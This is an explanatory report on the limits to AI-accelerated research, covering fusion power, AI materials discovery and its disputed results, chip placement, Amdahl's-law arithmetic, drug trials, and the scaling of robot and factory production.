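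A fusion plant running all year at 2,000 MW of fusion power would burn about 110 kg of tritium, but the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. The plant must therefore make its own by surrounding the plasma with a *blanket* that contains lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Since some neutrons and some tritium are always lost, the blanket also needs a material such as beryllium or lead, which releases extra neutrons when struck. Computers can simulate neutrons well, so AI can search through many blanket designs without building each one. Engineers still have to test whether they can extract the tritium fast enough from a hot, radioactive structure. Grout notes that no fusion device has yet run a breeding blanket and a turbine together.

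Running time has improved, but mostly in machines that do not produce much fusion power. The French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 1,337 seconds, about 22 minutes, in February 2025, but a power plant would have to run for months. AI control may help avoid sudden failures, and *Digital Twin framework development for SPARC and ARC* describes a digital twin that its designers hope will also track how much life each component has left. They note that ARC, the power plant CFS plans to build after SPARC, will have very few sensors. They suggest that a twin could make up for this by learning from a whole fleet of plants, though the first plant could not benefit from that.

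Data on plasma behaviour exists, but it is spread across many machines. *The IAEA Fusion Data Lake Project* (Gahle and Barbarino, 2026) describes an effort by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to pool this data in a form that AI can use. Pooling should help most with plasma physics, where AI is already most useful, but it can't supply measurements of neutron damage that nobody has made.

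### When developers expect to succeed

The IAEA's *World Fusion Outlook 2026* lists 26 planned fusion plants, with target dates from the early 2030s to the 2050s, according to Petronotícias' *AGÊNCIA INTERNACIONAL DE ENERGIA ATÔMICA VÊ AVANÇOS NA FUSÃO NUCLEAR*. ABC Color, Physics World and World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026) report some of the best-known dates:

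| Developer | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Electricity for Microsoft | From 2028 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Power plant in Virginia | 2030–2032 |
| Pacific Fusion | Power plant | Mid-2030s |
| Proxima Fusion | Power plant of the stellarator type, a twisted relative of the tokamak | 2035 |
| UK Fusion Energy | Pilot plant, STEP | 2040 |
| China | Commercial use of fusion | 2050 |

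Pacific Fusion only broke ground on its test site in New Mexico in August 2026.

Most companies share this optimism. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) reports that 71% of the 56 companies in an industry survey expect a fusion plant to supply the grid by the 2030s. The Financial Times article gives the figure as 32 of 45 respondents, also 71%, so 11 companies apparently did not answer. The companies that skipped the question may well have had no date in mind.

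ITER's Alain Bécoulet rules out connecting a fusion plant to the grid within the next five to ten years. He expects fusion to join the energy mix only in the last decade of this century. If he is right about the next ten years, Helion and CFS will miss their dates, and Proxima probably will too. DIW Berlin (2026), a German economic research institute, also called fusion electricity a distant prospect.

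Both sides have something at stake. Developers need investors, and one senior fusion executive told the Financial Times that some companies make up their electricity prices to attract money. Bécoulet works for a slow public project that competes with start-ups for attention and funds. His doubts about short bursts of power also apply less to designs like Helion's, which aims to produce electricity from rapidly repeated pulses. Helion says its 2028 target reflects its experience building seven prototypes.

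SPARC will test only part of this disagreement. Passing Q = 1 would be strong evidence that CFS understands the plasma, but it would not show whether walls last, blankets breed enough tritium or plants run reliably. The industry survey lists resilient materials, power efficiency and tritium as the main long-term challenges. AI has helped least with materials and tritium, so its contributions so far are a weak reason to expect fusion plants much earlier.

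Money is less clearly an obstacle. Private fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026. The total so far is $14.24 billion according to the industry survey, and $21.9 billion according to the investment firm FusionX, in the IAEA report. FusionX covers 92 companies, compared with the survey's 56, and includes all committed capital, which probably explains much of the gap. It estimates that the industry may need another $80 billion over the next 20 years to reach commercialization. That averages $4 billion a year, slightly less than companies raised in the year to July 2026. But investors would have to keep investing until the mid-2040s, well after most of the target dates that now attract them.

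### New materials: proposing, making and identifying

AI has proposed new materials much faster than laboratories can make them. The best-known example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system presented in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023). GNoME looks for *stable* crystals, those that could not lower their energy by breaking up into other compounds. It creates candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicts the energy of each. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics then checks the most promising ones, and the network learns from the results.

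The share of GNoME's chosen candidates that passed the check rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% by the end. GNoME found 381,000 new crystals that it predicted to be stable, and other laboratories had already made 736 of the structures independently. This is good evidence that many of the predictions are sound, but not that the materials are useful. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the results in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known compounds, and some contained scarce radioactive elements.

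The next step is to make the compounds. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software picks the first recipes from published research and suggests new ones if those fail. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as new, in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, and 37% of them worked.

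Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, rechecked the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The main error was mistaking disordered compounds for new, ordered ones. For a crystal containing two metals, the computer predicts an ordered version, in which each metal has its own positions. In the real product, the metals often share the same positions at random, and chemists may have known that disordered version for decades. The X-ray patterns of the two versions can be almost the same, apart from a few faint peaks. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably known compounds of this kind. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that people could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous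 laboratory could do.

A similar problem arose in 2025. Microsoft researchers used an AI called MatterGen to design a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen with a chosen stiffness, and a laboratory made it. The measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the material was a disordered compound already reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

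Automated laboratories have done better when the goal is to improve something they can measure directly. In 2025 researchers at MIT reported on CRESt, a system that combines robots with AI models that read the scientific literature. To find a better fuel-cell catalyst, it explored more than 900 combinations of ingredients and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months. The best catalyst contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Part of that gain reflects palladium's high price, but the power output was also a record for that kind of cell.

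Some laboratories have also made each experiment yield more data. A team at North Carolina State University makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a liquid that flows through a thin tube. Most such systems measure a reaction only after it finishes. In 2025 the team began changing the mixture continuously and measuring it every half second, which gave at least ten times as much data in the same time.

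In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making one protein fell by 40%. The result applies only to that protein, and people still prepared the chemicals.

### Chip design

Chip design shows how AI performs when a computer can do nearly all the testing. Before making a chip, engineers must decide where to put its large components, mostly blocks of memory. Poor placement means longer wires, which make the chip slower or use more power. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained an AI to place the blocks one at a time. A quick calculation scored each finished layout on wire length and crowding. After training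 on earlier designs, the AI could produce a layout for a new one in under six hours, while human experts could need months.

Google has used this method, now called AlphaChip, in several generations of its AI chips. In 2024 the company reported that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks of one chip with 3.2% less wire than human experts, and 25 blocks of a later chip with 6.2% less. These gains are modest, but Google makes these chips in large numbers.

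Other researchers questioned whether the AI was better than existing software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the method and found that older optimization techniques often did as well or better. Google replied that the researchers had not first trained the AI on earlier designs and had used much less computing power. The dispute hardly affects the broader point that software can now do the job well.

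### Where AI speeds up research most

AI speeds up research most where it has plenty of data to learn from and researchers can test new ideas easily. Chip layout meets both conditions, because a computer can score each attempt. Plasma control nearly meets them, since researchers can train an AI in a simulator and then test it on a real tokamak for a few pulses. Researchers could also generate plenty of data for the surrogates for plasma simulations by running the slower programs.

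A sample of fusion material, by contrast, may need years of neutron bombardment before anyone knows whether it will last, so even an excellent AI has very few results to learn from. AI can still help by reducing the number of samples that engineers need to test.

The A-Lab's mistakes suggest that fast tests are not enough if the software often misreads the results. Confirming that a compound is new takes careful analysis, and an automated laboratory that makes 20 samples a day can produce wrong answers faster than experts can correct them. A fuel cell's power output is much harder to misread, which may be why CRESt's best catalyst is a more convincing result than the A-Lab's 41 compounds, although the A-Lab did far more of its work without people.

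## If AI could do all the thinking, what would still take time?

Building things, testing them and waiting for results would still take time. If a project spends most of its years on construction and tests, AI that did the thinking instantly would not double its speed. The project could go much faster if AI also reduced the number of tests needed, ran more of them at once or automated construction. People disagree about how much AI could do this.

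Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked this question in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The AI has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to run.

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a task, and how soon? He calls this the *returns to intelligence*. Where they are low, something else is holding up the work, and he lists five candidates:

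- The outside world moves at its own speed. Animal experiments can take months and human ones years, and each experiment often depends on the result of the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and smarter physicists would have the same results.
- Some systems are inherently hard to predict. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately buys only ten more days.
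- People set limits through laws, habits and governments. Some of these protect patients. Amodei thinks others held back nuclear power and supersonic flight for poor reasons.
- Physical law sets limits too. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. For instance, AI might develop a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. He guesses that such an AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments and new equipment need a minimum number of attempts.

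### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Computer engineers face the same problem when they speed up only part of a program. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out the limit in 1967, and engineers now call the formula *Amdahl's law*:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

A ten-year project with four years of thinking and six of building and testing has a p of 0.4. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks and the whole project takes 6.04 years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Making the thinking a million times faster would save only about two more weeks.

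To finish ten times sooner, the project would have to fit into one year. That leaves 0.96 years for building and testing, so the physical work would also have to go more than six times faster. Once thinking takes almost no time, the speed of the project depends almost entirely on the speed of the physical work:

| Speed of building and testing | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
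| Unchanged | 6.04 years | 1.7 times |
| Twice as fast | 3.04 years | 3.3 times |
| Four times as fast | 1.54 years | 6.5 times |
| Ten times as fast | 0.64 years | 15.6 times |

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the amount of building and testing stays the same. Faster thinking saves less than the formula predicts if engineers already design the turbine while crews pour the foundations, but better thinking saves more if it makes a test unnecessary. Most of the dispute is about how many tests AI could make unnecessary.

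### The case that the limits bind hard

Drug development is the usual example. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, according to the industry group PhRMA, cited in CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. Human testing typically takes seven of those years, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If a drug takes 12 years, an AI that did everything except human testing instantly would make the process only 1.7 times faster.

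Teslo (2026) argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that clinical trials and regulation will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. She points to "Eroom's law", the decades-long fall in the number of new drugs per dollar of research while scientific tools became far more powerful. Similarly, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged.

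Both trends are ambiguous. They may mean that trials and other practical obstacles matter more than ideas, or that researchers found the easy ideas first and now need more intelligence. A stronger example from Teslo is "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. Scientists know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing costs, which regulation pushes up, are an obstacle.

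The drug industry's experience in 2026 fits her argument so far. Large companies told reporters that AI had cut the time to produce new molecules and get them to the clinic by as much as half. But the number of AI-enabled drugs in human testing rose only from about 117 to 129 in the eight months to March. Waqas Haque, a doctor at the University of Chicago who helped compile those figures, expects the number to rise sharply over the next few years but doesn't think regulators will approve the drugs any sooner.

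In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University say they expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people must turn each new ability into products and then reorganize their work around them. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving brought in better data. That took more than two decades, because developers could not put a car on more roads until it was safe enough on the ones it already used.

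That comparison probably overstates how long safety alone takes. For much of those two decades the software was not good enough, and a better AI might have needed fewer miles to learn. In Narayanan and Kapoor's other main example, electric factories, the motors already worked. Productivity gains still took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

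Economists apply similar arithmetic to whole economies. They call a step that holds back all the others a *weak link*. In 1986 cold weather made a few rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger brittle, and the shuttle exploded even though most of its other parts were sound. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines did some share s of the economy's work at no cost and without limit:

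new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

σ measures how easily more of a plentiful kind of work can make up for a scarce kind. When σ is 0.5, the result is the same as Amdahl's law with an infinite speed-up. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and find that unlimited free automation of a third of the economy, roughly all the work people do at computers, would raise output by less than a fifth.

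The result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, output would rise to about 3.4 times its old level. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Past growth suggests that σ is low. Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year (cited in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

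But computers did only some kinds of work, and growth could speed up if machines eventually do all of it. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, where machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, because its author expects automation to come sooner. Neither figure gives a date for any particular technology, and Epoch AI points out that economic output may be a poor guide to when people could build a specific machine.

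### How the limits could loosen

Some people expect AI to get past the physical limits very quickly. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks a large population of superhuman AIs would probably need only a year or two to invent technologies such as spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argues more modestly that nobody can be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. This is a fair reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a fast route exists. It is more useful to consider each proposed way around the limits separately.

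Running experiments in parallel produces more results, but the first one doesn't arrive any sooner. Nearly nine in ten drugs fail in human trials. If a company tested 22 independent candidates at once, each with a one in ten chance of success, it would have a 90% chance that at least one worked. It would still have to wait seven years to find out, though testing them one after another could take a lifetime. A health service waiting for one particular cure would still need to plan around the seven years. Experiments also cannot run in parallel when each depends on the result of the last, so a chain of ten two-week experiments takes 20 weeks, however many laboratories are free.

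**Choosing experiments better** can shorten such chains. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk says AI has cut the rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four, reducing the total from about 64 weeks to 12. Sanofi saved at least a year on an asthma drug because an AI-based analysis let it skip a study of doses. Each saving is about a year out of the 10 to 15 it takes to develop a drug.

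Better choices of drug candidates could matter more if they reduced failures. Dwarkesh Patel made this point to Amodei in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, noting that most trials fail because the drug does not work. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in three, a company would need only six candidates, not 22, for a 90% chance of at least one success. Drugs would be far cheaper to develop, though each trial would take as long as before. There is little sign of such an improvement yet. According to Kalinic in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Vertex Pharmaceuticals tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug on its own.

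The strongest evidence for high returns to intelligence comes from discoveries that needed no new equipment. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks hundreds of such discoveries could still be made by connecting existing knowledge. He bases that on a handful of famous successes, which cannot show how many are left.

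**Cheap machine labour** would shorten the building work. Suppose that the ten-year project's six physical years consist of four years of labour and two of waiting for concrete to harden, large parts to arrive and endurance tests to finish. Robots that worked at human speed for all 168 hours of the week, instead of a crew's 40, would cut the labour to less than a year. The project would then take about three years instead of ten, a speed-up of 3.3. Even with unlimited robots, it would take at least two years unless the waits were shortened. Engineers can shorten some of them, for example by making parts in a factory while the foundations set. No robot can yet do most construction work, and building enough capable robots would take time.

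**Changing the rules** could save time where people cause the delays. Amodei argues that drug trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and sample-size calculations support this. Suppose 20% of patients with a disease die within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts this to 18%, researchers need about 6,000 patients on the drug and another 6,000 without it. For a drug that cuts deaths to 10%, about 200 in each group are enough. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators authorized them in about nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been possible.

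Even an excellent drug needs a large trial to show that it is safe. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. If the side effect takes five years to appear, they also have to wait five years. AI could help by finding early warning signs in the blood, but researchers would first need long studies to confirm that the signs were reliable.

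Institutions can change quickly when governments want them to. Teslo writes that Chinese biotechnology firms had no share of big Western drug companies' licensing deals a decade ago and now account for more than half, and she treats China as a natural experiment in faster trials. But political will is often missing. She notes that people have known how to build better housing for decades, yet housing is more expensive than ever. An employee of an AI laboratory responded to her point by saying that AI would soon be extremely persuasive, but she was not convinced.

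Patel doubts that institutions are the real obstacle. He argues that AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because it can read the company's files in minutes and its copies can share what they learn. If companies are slow to use AI, he suspects it is because AI cannot yet do the job. Amodei answered that large companies need their lawyers and security staff to approve new tools, even when developers can install them at once. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast", and worries that so many new drugs will overwhelm the approval system.

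In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Amodei made a bolder prediction in a video for investors, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade". If human testing still took seven years, AI would have until about the end of 2029 to invent all the treatments. That would leave no time for a second attempt, or for getting the drugs to everyone who needs them. Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, called the prediction unlikely because getting proof from human trials takes time. Neither man is neutral, since Ricks runs a possible competitor and Amodei was selling shares, but the arithmetic supports Ricks. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei said more cautiously that trials and experiments would still take time, though AI could speed them up substantially.

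### How much could computers work out without measuring?

If computers could predict the result of a test accurately enough, nobody would need to run it. Physics sometimes makes this possible. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels, but not gunpowder, could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel. Today engineers can simulate a chip's circuits before making the chip.

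Predicting how a new material will behave is much harder, although physicists have known the main equation since 1926. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave, and electrons largely determine whether a material is strong, stable or conductive. But solving it directly takes too much computing. A water molecule has ten electrons, each with three coordinates, so a table covering just ten possible values for each coordinate would hold 10^30 numbers. Every further electron would multiply that by 1,000. Greater intelligence doesn't shrink the table, but it can help researchers find a good approximation that avoids it.

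The approximation that chemists trust most, a form of *coupled cluster theory*, usually gets the energies of small molecules right to within about 0.04 electronvolts (eV, a tiny unit of energy used for single atoms). Chemists call this "chemical accuracy". But doubling the size of the molecule makes the calculation take about 128 times as long, so the method is impractical for most materials.

For those, researchers mostly use *density functional theory*, which tracks the overall density of the electrons rather than each electron separately. Doubling the size of the system makes the calculation take only about eight times as long. This is the slower calculation that GNoME, Google DeepMind's crystal-finding system, used to check its candidates. The method would be exact if researchers knew one term in its equations, but they have to approximate it.

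The resulting errors are small but important. A 2015 paper on the Open Quantum Materials Database compared the database's calculations with experiments and found that the energy released when a compound forms was off by about 0.1 eV per atom on average. Some of that difference came from the experiments, since different measurements of the same compound disagreed by about 0.08 eV per atom. An error of 0.1 eV is acceptable for some purposes. But the speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it, and at room temperature an error of 0.1 eV in that energy changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 50.

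The theory can be less accurate for other properties. Its standard versions put silicon's band gap, which determines how silicon behaves in a chip, at about 0.6 eV, while the measured value is 1.1 eV. Better methods come much closer but need far more computing.

Heat also makes stability harder to predict. The usual calculation describes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, but laboratories make many materials in furnaces. At about 1,000 kelvin (730°C), randomly mixing two metals across the same positions can add up to 0.06 eV per atom of stability relative to an ordered arrangement, which is easily enough to change which compound forms. This helps explain why the A-Lab at Berkeley, working from predictions of ordered crystals, seems to have made disordered ones.

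AI can speed up these calculations by learning to imitate density functional theory. The imitation can run thousands of times faster, which lets researchers simulate millions of atoms, but it copies the theory's errors. AI can also improve the theory itself. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained an AI on highly accurate calculations to replace the unknown term, and it reached chemical accuracy on the energies of small molecules. Further progress of this kind seems likely, since computers can do most of the work. Solid metals and materials whose electrons interact strongly are harder because there are fewer accurate results to learn from.

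AI can also learn from past measurements instead of modelling the physics. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed physics-based models developed over decades this way. But it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, and few other fields have such a collection. The computational chemist Rich Law, quoted by Kalinic, says that data exists for less than 1% of biology.

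Long-term wear is the hardest thing to compute. A grain of iron one thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 85 billion atoms, and a simulation that follows each atom must advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. A computer running a million steps per second would take about 32 years to simulate one second. More computers can handle more atoms, but they can't run the steps in parallel, because each step starts from the result of the last.

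Researchers get around this with simpler models that skip the uneventful stretches, but they need measurements to check that the models have left out nothing important. Few such measurements exist for the wall of a fusion reactor. Even if AI narrowed a thousand possible alloys to ten and engineers tested all ten at once, they would still have to wait for the damage to develop.

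## How fast could robots, factories and power supply grow?

Even after a design works, it takes years to build enough copies to change much. Unlike software, which people can download, every robot or power plant needs its own metal, parts and factory time. According to 2026 estimates, a surge in demand could raise production of humanoid robots from about 16,000 a year to several million within three years, and an economy run entirely by robots might double in size every year or two. The second estimate assumes robots far better than any that exist.

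How long the gap lasts depends mainly on the *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity takes to double. Suppose the world wanted 100 million humanoids a year, roughly the number of motor vehicles it makes. Increasing output from 16,000 a year to that level would take between 12 and 13 doublings. That is about six years if output doubles every six months, 13 years if every year, and 38 years if every three years.

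### How many robots factories make now

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated robot output for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They had also rated robots' skills for Epoch AI.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
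| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot output is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière trust that trend least. Doubling output is easier from a few thousand robots than from a few million, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière think quadrupeds are a better guide, because customers use them for inspection and security.

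Humanoid robot shipments have kept to the trend so far. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. That is a doubling time of just over six months. Yu's (2026) *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* gives a slightly higher count.

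Useful robots are much rarer. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. The count excludes consumer and military robots, which may partly explain why it is lower than Epoch AI's 16,000. The federation also says that many of the 7,000 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were testing no more than a few dozen each. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) concludes that Chinese mass production exceeds proven demand.

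### What if everybody suddenly wanted robots?

Denain and Rivière studied cases in which a war made a product urgent. US fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks the factor was about 1.4. US synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, but the industry took four years to build even with huge government spending.

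Since the war in Ukraine began, small-drone makers that started in workshops without proper factories have reached an output of more than two million drones a year. But worldwide output was already growing before the war, and its growth rate rose only from 11% to 32% a year.

Denain and Rivière apply the range from 1.4 to 2.2 to robots. Quadruped output, which now grows about 2.3-fold a year, would grow three- to fivefold, doubling every five to eight months. Output of robot arms, drones and other established types would double every 10 to 16 months. Actual growth could be faster than this range implies, because a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than a tank. It could also be slower, because a wartime government can order a car factory to make tanks.

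Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though converting an old car plant can take only six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so labour would not be the main problem.

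Parts are a bigger constraint. Precision *reducers*, sets of gears that turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint, would run out first. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so that supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Production of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. The true limit is lower because other machines need reducers too.

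More complicated hands would lower it further. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators (motorized joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But reducers are easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese manufacturers are expanding production. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold. Most other parts are less likely to limit production. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

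Denain and Rivière suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual jobs. Based on the past cases alone, they would expect production to reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. But manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for reducers, so Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

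They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run everything. Robots that build robots, or AI that manages the expansion better than people could, would raise their figures. But if robots are not good enough by the end of 2027, demand will not jump, and output will probably be nearer to what market analysts expect. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 humanoids in 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. J.P. Morgan expects 300,000 to 400,000 a year from the United States alone, according to Reuters' *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*.

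### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they label a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought consider what would happen once machines could make more of themselves. They divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through a phone's camera and telling them what to do next. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, tiny machines build things atom by atom.

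Davidson and Hadshar think having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three rough estimates: individual workers become twice as productive, better-run firms produce three times as much, and office workers moving into manual jobs double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which they round down to 10.

A tenfold increase in output is probably too high an estimate. The threefold gain from better-run firms comes from comparing the average firm with exceptional ones. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, examined a similar gap in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). A factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs, but only about a third of such differences come from things AI could fix, such as poor management. Fixing those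 would add roughly 17% to the average factory's output. Producing ten times as much would also take far more steel, machinery and electricity, which better instructions cannot provide.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year for robot factories, using two methods. One starts from existing factories. US manufacturers produce about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they own. If all that value became more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think abundant AI labour would make factories two to four times as productive, cutting the doubling time to a year or less.

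The other estimate starts from the robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night works three times the hours, and if it is also twice as productive, it does $240,000 of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But to multiply that fast, robots would also have to build new factories in weeks, which is extremely expensive if it is possible at all. Allowing for that, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one to two years, or about one year if AI also replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

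Growth would then speed up. Manufacturing usually gets cheaper with experience, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost of making one halves. At half the cost, the robots multiply twice as fast. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, so there are 512 times as many robots after little more than five years. This pattern has to break down, because it would otherwise produce an infinite number of robots after six years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a limit of days or weeks per doubling, because fruit flies and rats breed about that fast.

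### Counting what every industry buys

Binder replaced these rough estimates with detailed official data. Every five years the US government surveys what each industry buys from the others. The resulting *input-output tables*, a tool the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, show, for example, how much steel goes into cars and how much electricity goes into steel. Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns.

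A simplified example with one industry shows how to calculate the growth rate. Suppose $100 of factories and machines makes $90 of goods a year. Production uses up $20 of those goods as materials, and $10 replaces worn-out equipment. If workers cost nothing and nobody consumes anything, the remaining $60 becomes new factories and machines. The stock grows by 60% a year, and if each new machine starts producing at once, it doubles in about 14 months. Binder did the same calculation for 398 industries together, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that grows fastest.

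Today's economy grows far more slowly because a factory without workers is useless. People consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If robots could do the work, it would make sense to invest much more. Binder added the obstacles one at a time, for factories that run day and night with normal breaks for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Time for the economy to double |
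|---|---|
| Free labour, with everything reinvested | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
| Poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels | 12 months |
| Time to build factories and install equipment | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months |

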